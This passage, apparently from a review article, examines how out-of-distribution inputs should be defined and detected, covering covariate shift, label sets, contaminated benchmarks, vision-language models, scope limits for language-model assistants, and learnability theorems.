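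These results are a problem for both views. If a detector should ignore covariate shift, it shouldn't react to ink of any colour. A detector meant to catch harmful covariate shift should succeed more often when the ink does more harm to the classifier, but detection success was only weakly related to that harm.

The experiments also support a weaker claim than the argument about ill-posed tasks makes. A loss of 20 points shows that purple ink makes this classifier unreliable, but not that the image no longer contains enough information for a diagnosis. The charts in the main comparison covered less than a tenth of the image, so most of the lesion was probably still visible, and a dermatologist might have had no trouble diagnosing it.

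Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that covariate shifts range from harmless to severe, with no agreed boundary between the two, so they specify which artefacts count as OOD in each dataset. This makes their experiments clear, but a hospital still has to decide which artefacts its own detector should catch.

Yang and colleagues allow for this position by making an exception for medical and privacy-sensitive systems, for which OOD can mean P(X) ≠ P′(X). They also call research on detecting covariate shift controversial because it conflicts with generalisation. Taken literally, their exception would require a clinic's system to refuse every photograph from a new camera, including those on which it was as accurate as before, because the camera would change P(X).

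### Two compromises

The survey's looser definition, under which inputs are OOD if a model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to them, is meant to accommodate both sides. Under this definition, wolves are always OOD for a classifier without a label for them, but a dog in fog is OOD only for a classifier that fails in fog.

This is reasonable advice for someone building a system, but a poor basis for a benchmark. A test image could be OOD for one classifier and not for another with the same labels and training data, so nobody could sort the images before running the classifier. It is also unclear when a model "cannot" generalise. A classifier may label one image of a dog in fog correctly by luck, so the question makes sense only for a group of inputs, and someone then has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

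Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, propose to define OOD relative to an intended distribution, D_I, which covers everything the builder means the classifier to handle. It is wider than the training distribution. If the training photographs show sitting birds only in trees, the intended distribution may also include birds sitting on snow or water. The intended set of inputs is

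X_I = {x : D_I(x) > ε}

for some small positive ε. An input is OOD if the intended distribution gives a low probability to the part of it that matters for the label. A picture of a dog is OOD for the bird classifier, and so is a tree with no bird in it. A picture too dark or blurry for anyone to label is OOD as well.

Kaur and colleagues tested the idea with nine classes, including cup, banana and zebra. They took their training photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They also used VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by people with impaired vision and labelled with any quality problems. They counted clear VizWiz photographs of the nine classes as ID, and blurry, badly exposed or obstructed ones as OOD, along with COCO photographs of other objects, such as fire hydrants.

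A classifier trained on the COCO images was 74% accurate on COCO test images and 68% accurate on clear VizWiz photographs. Rejecting all of these VizWiz photographs because of covariate shift would have discarded about two correct answers for every wrong one.

Their detector works in three steps.

1. A segmentation network assigns each pixel of the image to one of the known classes or to the background.
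2. The detector discards the background pixels.
3. It averages the highest softmax probability over the remaining pixels and rejects the image if the average is too low.

Existing detectors tended to score the clear VizWiz photographs as more unusual than the COCO test images, but the new detector did not. It separated the poor-quality photographs from the COCO test images with an AUROC of 0.97, or 0.99 with a refined version of the score. On the unknown COCO objects, its AUROC was at least 28 points higher than the existing detectors'.

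Ignoring the background helped most when the background was misleading. Kaur and colleagues used pictures of water or land without birds as OOD data for a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds. Their detector had an FPR95 of 1%, compared with 58% for the best of the five existing detectors. When the OOD data were pictures of bald men and the classifier distinguished grey from non-grey hair, the figures were 26% and 71%.

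The method's weak point is that nobody can sample from the intended distribution. Kaur and colleagues estimate it by removing the backgrounds from the training images, and assume that the result differs from the intended distribution by at most some amount δ. They prove that with more training images, the error of their estimate shrinks until it is no larger than δ, but more data of the same kind can't reduce δ. If the training set contains no birds in fog, removing backgrounds won't add any. The method therefore suits changes of background better than changes to the object's appearance.

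As a definition, though, the intended distribution has an advantage over both P(X) ≠ P′(X) and the survey's looser wording. The builder can specify that it includes birds on snow and excludes unreadable pictures without first checking which images a particular network classifies correctly.

### A second test for unreadable inputs

Covariate shift is not by itself a reason to reject an input, because the input still has a correct label. People can often supply that label, and the classifier may be able to as well. Anthony and colleagues are still right that a detector should reject some inputs from known classes, but it doesn't follow that the detector should target covariate shift.

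Covariate shift by definition leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, but it can move the inputs to a region where P(Y | X) was always uncertain. For example, adding fog to photographs of cats and dogs is a covariate shift, whether the fog is thin or thick. In thin fog, a picture that looks like a dog is still almost certainly a dog. In thick enough fog, the same grey picture could equally well show either animal, so each has a probability of 50% and no classifier could be right more than half the time.

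An input can be unreadable without any covariate shift. If one in every 50 training photographs was blurred beyond recognition, such photographs are part of the training distribution, and a detector of covariate shift should accept them even though no one could label them from the picture. The same detector should reject a recognizable dog in thin fog if the training photographs contained no fog.

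The label-disjoint definition therefore needs to be paired with a test of whether the input contains enough information to choose between the labels. In principle, Chow's rule is such a test. It would reject a picture whose two possible labels each have a true probability of 50%, provided that a rejection is penalized less than half as much as an error. In practice, a network's softmax probabilities can be far too high on degraded images for the rule to work. Developers can also use quality annotations like those in VizWiz to train and check such a test.

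It seems better to keep the two tests separate than to call everything they reject OOD, because the rejections have different remedies. The builder can add a label for wolves if they keep appearing, and the user can retake an unreadable picture.

Neither test would reject a clearly visible lesion next to purple ink, even though the classifier in Anthony and colleagues' experiment was 20 points less accurate on such images. The label is in Y and the picture is readable, so the problem is the classifier, and more training images with ink might fix it. Until then, a rule for rejecting these images has to refer to that classifier's errors, as error-based definitions of OOD do.

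## When is a label outside the label set?

The label-disjoint definition is easiest to apply when an input shows one thing with an agreed name that isn't in the label set, such as a picture of a horse given to a classifier for cats and dogs. It is harder to apply to a husky, which is also a dog, to a street scene that includes a parked truck among other objects, or to random noise, which has no name. Some newer models don't have a fixed label set. Developers can settle some of these cases, but not all, by stating more exactly what each label covers.

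### Is an unseen breed out-of-distribution?

Suppose a classifier with the labels cat, dog and truck receives a photograph of a husky. "Husky" isn't one of its labels, but "dog" is correct, so the usual reason for rejecting an input, that no label is correct, doesn't apply. A second classifier has 100 labels, each a breed of dog other than husky. None of its labels is correct, so it should reject the same photograph.

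Scheirer and colleagues assumed that classes are never nested in this way. Researchers who combine image collections can't assume this, because some collections use more specific labels than others. *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives the example of "cat" in CIFAR-10 and "tabby cat" in Tiny ImageNet, and argues that earlier methods wrongly treat such images as OOD.

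The difficulty comes from assuming that every input has a single true label. Let C(x) instead be the set of all labels that correctly describe input x, whether or not the classifier has them. The input is then OOD when

C(x) ∩ Y = ∅

which means that no label in Y is correct for it.

| Input | C(x) includes | OOD for {cat, dog, truck}? | OOD for 100 breeds other than husky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | husky, dog, animal | no | yes |
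| Street with a parked truck | street, truck, vehicle | no | yes |
| Teapot | teapot, container | yes | yes |
| Random noise | nothing | yes | yes |

On this reading, coarser labels leave fewer inputs outside the label set. If a builder added the label "object", no photograph of an object would be OOD, but the classifier would be less useful.

Long and colleagues tested how the fineness of the labels affects detection. They trained one network to tell apart 100 of the dog breeds in ImageNet-1K. For a second network, they merged the 100 breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 classes of other things. They tested whether 15 detection methods could separate photographs of the 100 breeds from photographs of 26 unseen breeds. Every method had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53 with the merged label, while 14 of the 15 were between 0.69 and 0.77 with separate labels.

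Their explanation is that training teaches a classifier to respond only to features that distinguish its classes. Suppose cats and dogs differ on average in snout length but not in coat length. Training a classifier with only those two labels doesn't teach it to use coat length, so it responds to a breed with an unusually long coat as it would to any other dog. For linear classifiers, Long and colleagues prove that the outputs can't separate a new class from a known one if the two differ only in directions along which the known classes have the same average. Their result for neural networks needs further assumptions, such as independent input features.

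They conclude that an unseen breed is an acceptable OOD input for an ImageNet classifier, which has many breed labels, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because that classifier couldn't detect it. The conclusion is right, but a better reason is that the unseen breed is ID for the CIFAR-10 classifier. "Dog" is a correct answer, so the classifier's builder should want an AUROC of 0.5. An undetectable input can still be OOD, as the unlisted twin is for the face classifier.

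The same pictures can also be labeled in different ways. In another experiment, Long and colleagues used images of 300 kinds of object in five styles. When they trained a network to name the objects, detectors separated new objects from known ones with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.76. When they trained a second network to name the style instead, the AUROCs fell to between 0.49 and 0.52. The second network had a correct label, "painting", even for a painting of an unfamiliar object.

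A classifier can use labels at more than one level of detail. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2022) proposes a classifier that gives coarser labels as the input becomes more ambiguous. For example, it can label a bird of an unknown species "bird", which tells the user more than a rejection would. The bird's species is outside the list of species, but "bird" is in the list of broader groups.

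### Labels with unclear boundaries

Judging labels by their meaning works only if the meaning is clear. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups words with the same meaning. One class has the keywords "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "Pongo pygmaeus". A Sumatran orangutan fits the first keyword but not the last, which is the scientific name for only the Bornean species.

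Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, in *In or Out?*, count an image as OOD only if it fits none of a class's keywords, so they exclude the Sumatran orangutan from their OOD data. They accept the northern elephant seal as OOD despite its resemblance to a sea lion, partly because sea lions have ears and elephant seals don't. WordNet's hierarchy isn't enough to automate all these decisions. It places "police dog" neither above nor below any breed, but most pictures of police dogs show German shepherds.

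Even ImageNet's own test images aren't all inside its label set. In 2026 one team relabelled its 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. A second team, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), re-examined those images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Two annotators judged each image separately, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and they recorded a verdict only if all three agreed.

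Researchers found 655 images of things that have a definite name but no ImageNet-1K label, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray". More than half showed a close relative of the assigned class, such as a different breed or a species from the same genus. These images came through the same collection process as the ordinary test images, so a detector can't use differences in source to find them. No combination of classifier and detector rejected even half of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

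Even careful annotators can disagree about whether an image belongs outside the label set. Of the remaining images, 962 did show a known class, and the annotators could not settle on a label for 980. The earlier team had marked 474 images specifically as belonging to no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found a known class in 197 of those, or about two in five.

A better definition of "orangutan" would settle some disputes, but it can't determine which species a photograph shows when the animal is distant or partly hidden. Rozumnyi and colleagues excluded the 980 ambiguous images from their tests, which makes the benchmark cleaner but also removes the inputs to which the definition is hardest to apply.

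### Several objects in one picture

A photograph can have several correct labels because it shows several things, and each label describes only part of what it contains. A collection may therefore include pictures of known classes even if none of its label names matches one. For example, if "truck" is a known class, a photograph filed under "street" may show a truck.

Bitterwolf and his co-authors count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from a known class, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K and excluded unclear images from the count.

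| OOD test set | Images containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| The 360 classes in OpenMax's test | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The Places, Textures and plant sets are the ones used in the *ReAct* tests. The scene categories that Huang and Li believed ImageNet-1K lacked include "hayfield" and "underwater". However, ImageNet-1K has the class "hay", and the underwater pictures mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are also ImageNet-1K classes.

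*In or Out?* calls such cases categorical contamination, since the category itself overlaps with a known class. Researchers can fix it by comparing what the two sets of labels mean. Incidental contamination is harder to remove, because the labels don't reveal it. "Table knife" and "plate" are different categories, but many photographs of table knives also show plates. A program that could find all the known objects would have to solve much of the problem the dataset is meant to test, so the paper concludes that someone has to inspect every image.

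An out-of-distribution test set that contains objects from known classes can penalise the better classifier. One picture shows an almost empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is a known class. A strong network recognised the pole with high confidence, so the test counted a false acceptance. A weaker network recognised nothing and had low confidence, so the test credited it with rejecting the picture.

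Contamination also affects comparisons between detectors. When the team removed the contaminated images from Species, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability fell by 25.6 percentage points and that of the Mahalanobis score fell by 33.2. Suppose a detector rejected every truly OOD image in Species and accepted 95% of the remaining 57%, as it does with ordinary ID images. Its measured FPR95 would be about 54% (0.57 × 0.95), even though it made no mistakes on the OOD images.

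Benchmark builders have responded by cleaning their data. For its CIFAR tests, OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlap with known classes. *In or Out?* introduced NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its makers checked every image for known objects and removed pictures in which the unknown object wasn't visible, such as photographs of animal tracks.

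Zhang and colleagues use NINCO in the harder of their two ImageNet tests, but they combine it with 49,000 images from SSB-hard. If about two in five of the SSB-hard images contain a known class, as in the sample that Bitterwolf's team inspected, detectors are probably better at recognising unknown classes than their scores on this test suggest.

However, treating an image as in-distribution whenever it contains a known object doesn't suit every purpose. One contaminated image shows a flying fox, a large bat that ImageNet-1K has no label for, with oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges. "Orange" is correct if the user wants to know which known objects appear in the picture, but it is a mistake for someone counting wildlife, because the picture is of an unknown animal.

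A list of class names doesn't specify whether a label refers to an image's main subject or to anything visible in it. The builder can choose one of these rules and select training and test images to match. That makes C(x) clear for most images, but some have no obvious main subject. A user also can't learn from a single rejection that one object in the image is known and another isn't.

### Pictures with nothing to label

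Random noise has no correct label, so C(x) is empty and trivially disjoint from every label set. Noise is therefore OOD for every classifier, while the horse is OOD only for classifiers without a suitable label. We learn something about the label set when we find that the horse is OOD. For noise, it is more useful to know that there is nothing to classify than that the labels are disjoint.

Versions of the definition that assume every input has a true label don't reach this answer. Checking whether any label in Y is correct for the input doesn't require that assumption.

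Such inputs matter in practice because a camera can fail or something can cover its lens. *In or Out?* proposes 17 simple tests made of artificial images, including black, white and grey ones. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With a ConvNeXt network, ViM and the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while the maximum softmax probability rejected them all. A builder who expects blank images could also add the label "blank" and train on examples, which would make blank images a known class.

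Severe corruption can make it unclear whether a photograph still fits its original label. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) increased the brightness of CIFAR-10 images in steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. They consider a dinosaur clearly OOD for CIFAR-10, but ask whether the brightest version of one dog photograph still shows a dog.

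Whether a label is outside the label set depends on where the label comes from. A benchmark that alters a photograph of a dog normally keeps the label "dog", because its builder knows what the original showed. Someone who sees only the altered image may be unable to tell. In the extreme case, a photograph of a cat and one of a dog could both become the same plain white image. If the labels come from the original photographs, the correct label is "cat" for one copy and "dog" for the other, so C(x) no longer depends on the input alone.

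If we judge labels by appearance, C(x) is empty for the white image. But there is no natural point between a readable image and the white one at which "dog" stops being correct, and more precise class names won't create one. This is another reason to test separately whether an input is readable.

### Models that match images to any text

Vision-language models don't need a fixed list of labels. A model such as CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers. It learns from large collections of captioned images to give each image and its caption similar numbers. To classify an image, a user supplies some names, and the model selects the name whose numbers are closest to the image's. The user can change the names for the next image without retraining the model.

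The label-disjoint definition still applies if Y is the list of names the user supplies. An aeroplane is OOD when the names are cat, dog and truck, and becomes ID when the user adds "aeroplane". But a class missing from the list may now be in the model's training data, which probably includes thousands of captioned pictures of aeroplanes. Miyai and colleagues think these models have significantly shifted the definition of OOD detection and blurred its boundaries with neighbouring fields.

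Some detectors make use of what the model knows beyond the list. NegLabel, as Rozumnyi and colleagues describe it, adds many "negative" names that are unlike the known ones. It gives each image the score

s = (total similarity to known names) / (total similarity to known and negative names)

and rejects images with low scores. Each similarity in the formula is an exponential, like the terms in softmax. Suppose the aeroplane's similarities to cat, dog and truck are 1, 1 and 2, and its similarities to the negative names add up to 36. Softmax over the three known names would give "truck" a probability of 50%, but s is only 4/40, or 0.1. In the terms of Geng and colleagues, each negative name turns an unknown unknown class into an unknown known one, with a description but no labelled examples.

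Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Remains OOD?* that a label set no longer fully describes what such a model can recognise, since the model may recognise a class well even if it is missing from the set. They suggest testing directly whether the model recognises a given concept in a given picture. If the similarity between the concept and the picture is no higher than a threshold, they count the concept as OOD for that model.

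Similarity scores from different models aren't on the same scale, so each model needs its own threshold.

1. Take 2,000 background images, 500 from each of four standard collections.
2. Compare each image with 553 phrases of the form "a photo of" a concept, and keep its highest similarity.
3. Sort the 2,000 values from lowest to highest and use the 1,901st as the threshold.
4. Count a test image as recognised if its similarity to its own concept is above the threshold.

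This lets at most about 5% of new background images exceed the threshold for any phrase, provided they resemble the first 2,000.

The benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 560 concepts in seven categories, including fictional things, cultural blind spots and concepts that change over time. Its full set contains 30,752 images, collected from the web or generated by AI, and its harder subset contains 14,285. Across 37 models, recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set and from 0.5% to 59.6% on the harder subset. Models from 2025 averaged 72.5% on the full set, slightly less than the 74.6% for models from 2024.

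All 37 models did worse on the harder subset, partly because Luo and colleagues chose images for it that one CLIP model had scored as dissimilar to their assigned concepts. Some of these images may not show the concept at all, because the first round of checks removed unusable files but left incorrect search results for later filters.

A picture can count as "recognised" even if the model might choose the wrong name for it. For example, a photograph of a husky can exceed the threshold for "husky" and still be more similar to "wolf". The test also requires knowing the right concept in advance, so it can measure a model's knowledge but can't be used as a detector for new pictures.

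One comparison shows that whether a model recognises a concept is separate from whether the concept's label is in the label set. It used pet photographs as the ID data in an ordinary OOD test. The AUROC was 0.83 for both the full OOD set and its harder subset, even though the models recognised far fewer concepts in the subset. None of the labels in either set are in the list of pet breeds, whatever else the model knows.

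"Outside the label set" is a good description of when a vision-language model has no correct answer to give, though Luo and colleagues are right that it is a poor description of what the model can't recognise. A model that recognises every aeroplane will still label one incorrectly if the user's list contains only cat, dog and truck and the model must choose one of them.

### Topics, intents and tasks for language models

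Little changes for the many text classifiers that have a fixed list of labels. *MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers on four topics in each of 12 languages, then tests them on articles that include new topics. A French classifier that kept its four original labels fell from 34% to 18% accuracy as the number of topics in the test rose from six to ten.

A generative language model writes its label as text, so it can produce one outside the label set Y. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), the largest model did this for 100 of 39,172 test examples, with labels such as "shipping-issue". This breaks the premise that a classifier can output only labels in Y. But most of the new labels were plausible combinations of ideas already in Y, so they don't show that those examples belonged to unknown classes.

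A more direct approach is to add "out of scope" to the list of options. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) trains a model to use this option without any real out-of-scope requests. It shows the model an ordinary request with a few candidate labels, leaves out the correct one, and treats "out of scope" as the right answer. These examples satisfy the condition C(x) ∩ Y = ∅, where Y is the set of candidates shown.

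Errors in test labels affect text as well as images. The classifier in *Agentic Clustering* (2026) marked 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests as out-of-scope, along with 96 of the 4,500 requests labeled in-scope. Some of those 96 were correct because the test labels were wrong. For example, the test set labeled "my report card was lost help!" as a request about a lost bank card, but the writer meant a school report.

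Developers of assistants built on language models usually specify tasks rather than a list of possible answers, so these assistants need a broader idea of scope. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop assistant that is meant to handle order tracking and returns and should turn away requests for medical advice. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats the general problem of deciding whether a request x falls within an agent's scope S as OOD detection.

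In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to such a scope. They created 21 assistants by giving each model written instructions about its role and what it should refuse. They then asked questions within that role and multiple-choice exam questions unrelated to it. The largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99% of the in-scope questions and refused 99% of the exam questions. Llama-3.1 8B also accepted over 99% of the in-scope questions but refused only 25% of the exam questions.

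An image classifier with no label for horses should reject a photo of a horse because any label it gives will be wrong. A scheduling assistant may well answer a chemistry question correctly, so there must be another reason for it to refuse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a model that should only explain how to configure a clinical research platform. Diagnostic advice from this model may break regulations or professional rules even when it is technically correct.

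The label-disjoint definition depends on whether a correct answer is available, whereas S depends on what the developer permits. A more detailed description of S can help with unclear requests, such as a customer asking the shop assistant whether a medicine they want to return is still safe to take. But the boundary of S may not match any natural difference between requests. One test in *SCOPE* divides 77 kinds of banking request into 38 that the service handles and 39 that it doesn't. A language model could understand and answer requests from both groups, so only the developer's decision makes a request out of scope.

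## Can a detector recognise an unknown class?

Even with precisely defined labels, a builder may have no reliable way to detect inputs that fit none of them. Detectors usually have to learn from known classes alone. Whether that is enough depends on how closely unknown inputs resemble known ones and on which differences the classifier had to learn to tell the known classes apart.

### What it means for detection to be learnable

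In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues studied the question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In their setup, an algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled examples from the known classes. It returns a rule that gives every input either a known label or the label "OOD". In use, a share α of the inputs comes from unknown classes, and R(h) is the average loss of a rule h on this mixture. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm guarantees that

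average of R(A(S)) − lowest R(h) ≤ ε(n)

The average is over all the samples the algorithm might receive, the lowest R(h) is that of the best rule it could have returned, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The definition therefore allows errors, as long as the algorithm performs nearly as well as the best available rule.

One algorithm, with one ε(n), has to work for every pair of ID and OOD distributions that might occur. Some ordinary classification algorithms meet this standard for all distributions, but Fang and colleagues prove that no OOD detection algorithm meets it for all pairs, except in the trivial case where every available rule accepts the same inputs.

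### When known and unknown inputs overlap

Suppose each input is a single measurement, and a classifier is trained on two equally common classes. Cats are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and dogs between 5 and 6. The unknown class is wolves, spread evenly between 5.5 and 6.5.

A good rule rejects everything above 6, which catches half the wolves. The other half lie between 5.5 and 6, and so do half the dogs. Those dogs make up a quarter of all known inputs. If the rule accepts this range, its error rate is 0.5 × α. If it rejects the range, its error rate is 0.25 × (1 − α).

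| Share of wolves, α | Error rate if the rule accepts 5.5 to 6 | Error rate if it rejects 5.5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Accepting is better when wolves make up less than a third of the inputs, and rejecting is better when they make up more. But the training data contain only cats and dogs, so they look the same in both cases, and a million more examples would not help determine which is better.

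Fang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. If only one pair of distributions can occur, with any value of α below 1, detection is learnable exactly when

lowest R = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

for every such α, where R_in and R_out are a rule's average losses on ID and OOD inputs. In the example, a rule that accepts everything and separates cats from dogs has no loss on ID inputs. A rule that rejects everything has no loss on OOD inputs. The right-hand side is therefore zero, but the lowest R is 5% when α is 10%, so the condition fails.

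Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the problem remains with AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α. The unknown class might be foxes, spread between 4.5 and 5.5, instead of wolves. A detector should treat the largest dogs as the most unusual to rank wolves well, but the smallest dogs to rank foxes well, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

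Overlap is less damaging if the algorithm is given more information in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri use a definition in which α is known, and note that detection can then be learnable for some overlapping distributions. An algorithm that only had to handle these wolves, at a share of 10%, could accept everything up to 6.

### When they don't overlap

Detection may not be learnable even when no input can come from both a known and an unknown class. Fang and colleagues prove that it often isn't when the algorithm chooses from rules of limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it can be impossible even with no restriction on the rules and no limit on the number of training examples.

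Any finite sample has gaps. If two training dogs measure 5.21 and 5.22, an input at 5.215 could be another dog or a member of an unknown class that occurs only at that value. A rule that accepts inputs in the gaps may accept every unknown input, while a rule that rejects them may reject most new dogs. According to Garov and Chaudhuri, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α × (1 − α) for all non-overlapping pairs, where α is the share of inputs from the unknown class. If α is 10%, this limit is 9%, while accepting everything already gives an error rate of 10%.

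The rule the algorithm has to find can be very simple. In one example, the right rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, which is the unknown class. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that OOD detection is learnable when a perfect rule exists within a family simple enough for ordinary classification. The example disproves this, because a finite sample leaves out many of the numbers and the algorithm can't tell which of those is the unknown one.

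Detection becomes learnable if every unknown input is at least some distance τ from every known one and the algorithm is given τ. It can then accept every input less than τ from a training example. This rule never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer known inputs as the training sample grows. For example, if unknown classes are at least 1 away from the cats and dogs, and a training dog is at 5.2, the algorithm can safely accept everything between 4.2 and 6.2.

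Even then, it may be impossible to know in advance how many examples are enough, because the number can depend on how widely the known inputs are spread. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a sufficient number exists if the known inputs lie within a region of known size. They prove similar results without the gap τ, if the density of either the known or the unknown inputs changes gradually enough. For instance, dogs might become steadily rarer towards the edge of their range, so a detector that rejected inputs near the edge would wrongly reject few dogs.

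Fang and colleagues show that, for suitable neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^29,592 possible colour images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels per colour. The result does not guarantee that any feasible amount of training data would be enough.

The other result applies when the known data must come from one of a finite list of distributions and a single rule is nearly the best for each one, whatever unknown classes accompany it. Fang and colleagues think this fits practice because researchers have only a finite number of datasets, but that doesn't make the list finite, since infinitely many distributions could have produced any one dataset.

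### Near-OOD and far-OOD

These theorems do not determine which case a real classifier is in. Researchers usually describe the difference less formally, as near-OOD and far-OOD. Far-OOD data, such as handwritten digits given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, differ from the known classes in both meaning and style. Near-OOD data are similar to the known classes in meaning or style. CIFAR-100 photographs are an example, because they show other objects but come from the same source as CIFAR-10.

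Fang and colleagues define far-OOD detection as the case with a gap τ, and under suitable conditions this gap makes detection learnable. They suspect that some near-OOD tasks involve overlap and so may not be learnable, but they leave a theory of near-OOD detection as an open problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on both kinds of data. The table gives average AUROC for the maximum softmax probability and for the Mahalanobis score, which is based on distances between features.

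| Known classes | Softmax, near | Softmax, far | Mahalanobis, near | Mahalanobis, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Far-OOD data were easier to detect in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the softmax score on CIFAR-100, so data that look very different to people aren't always easier to detect. The ImageNet comparisons are less informative because Zhang and colleagues used "near" for the OOD datasets that were harder to detect. They did this because ImageNet's known classes are so varied that it was hard to sort the OOD datasets by meaning.

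Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) avoided this circularity in *Open-Set Recognition* by using ImageNet's hierarchy of categories to measure how far each unknown class was from the 1,000 known ones. They formed an easy set of 1,000 distant classes and a hard set of 1,000 close ones. AUROC was five to six points lower on the hard set than on the easy set. When they drew unknown classes at random and increased their number from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. Similarity to the known classes therefore affected detection much more than the number of unknown classes, the quantity on which the openness formula is based.

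### What detection scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that near-OOD failures occur because detection scores don't measure what users want to know, which is whether an input belongs to any known class. Scores computed from logits measure how unsure the network is about which known label fits, and scores computed from features measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data.

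To show how features can fail, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network classified its own classes with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance, because the network gave dogs almost the same features as cats. As Long and colleagues' explanation would predict, it had learned only what separates its own classes. Dogs have fur and legs, and either would be enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck.

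Three classes are few, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on the features of both ID and OOD images. An ordinary detector isn't trained on the OOD images, so the oracle indicates how well the features could separate the two groups if examples of both were available. On the harder OOD data, even the oracle couldn't fully separate them. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC an irreducible error, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

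A second experiment tested whether detectors fail because they use the wrong features. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the few directions that best distinguished one OOD dataset from the in-distribution data, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one dataset didn't suit others. With one network, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made textures and plants harder to detect. Choosing the right directions therefore requires knowing in advance what kind of OOD inputs the detector will receive.

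Scores based on uncertainty have a different problem, because many ImageNet photographs show several known objects and leave a network unsure which label to give, even though they are in-distribution. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of around 0.6 when they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of that confidence may be justified, since Bitterwolf's team found a known class in about a quarter of the texture images they inspected.

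Their example from language is weaker evidence. It uses a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors based on uncertainty scores, set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, accepted more than 95% of the pairs from a second collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so under the label-disjoint definition a detector should accept those pairs.

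Bayesian methods and ensembles are meant to measure uncertainty about the model, which is high when the training data are compatible with many models. More training data reduce this uncertainty but don't make unknown classes less likely to appear. Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data in a test with three known classes.

Another approach is to model how common each input is in the known data and reject the rare ones. Li and colleagues give an example in which a better model of the known data makes a worse detector. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model correctly centred on 0 assigns lower probability to inputs further from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the known data poorly, but it assigns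 lower probability to larger numbers and gets about 0.92. It would do very badly if the unknown inputs were centred on −2 instead. The best way to score inputs therefore depends on where the unknown inputs are, which can't be learned from the known data.

### Learning without labels

Training without labels can cause a similar failure. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* calls it label blindness and proves that it must occur under certain conditions.

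Suppose a network is trained on photographs of faces, without expression labels, to recognise when two altered copies come from the same photograph. It may be able to do this from the person's features alone, without representing the expression. If happy and sad faces are known and angry faces are unknown, the network may represent an angry photograph of Ann exactly as it represents a happy one, in which case no score computed from that representation can distinguish the two.

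The theorem divides an input x into two independent parts. Here x₁ is the person and x₂ is the expression. The training task depends only on x₁, and the network compresses x into a representation z that keeps no more than the task requires. The theorem then states that

I(x₂; z) = 0

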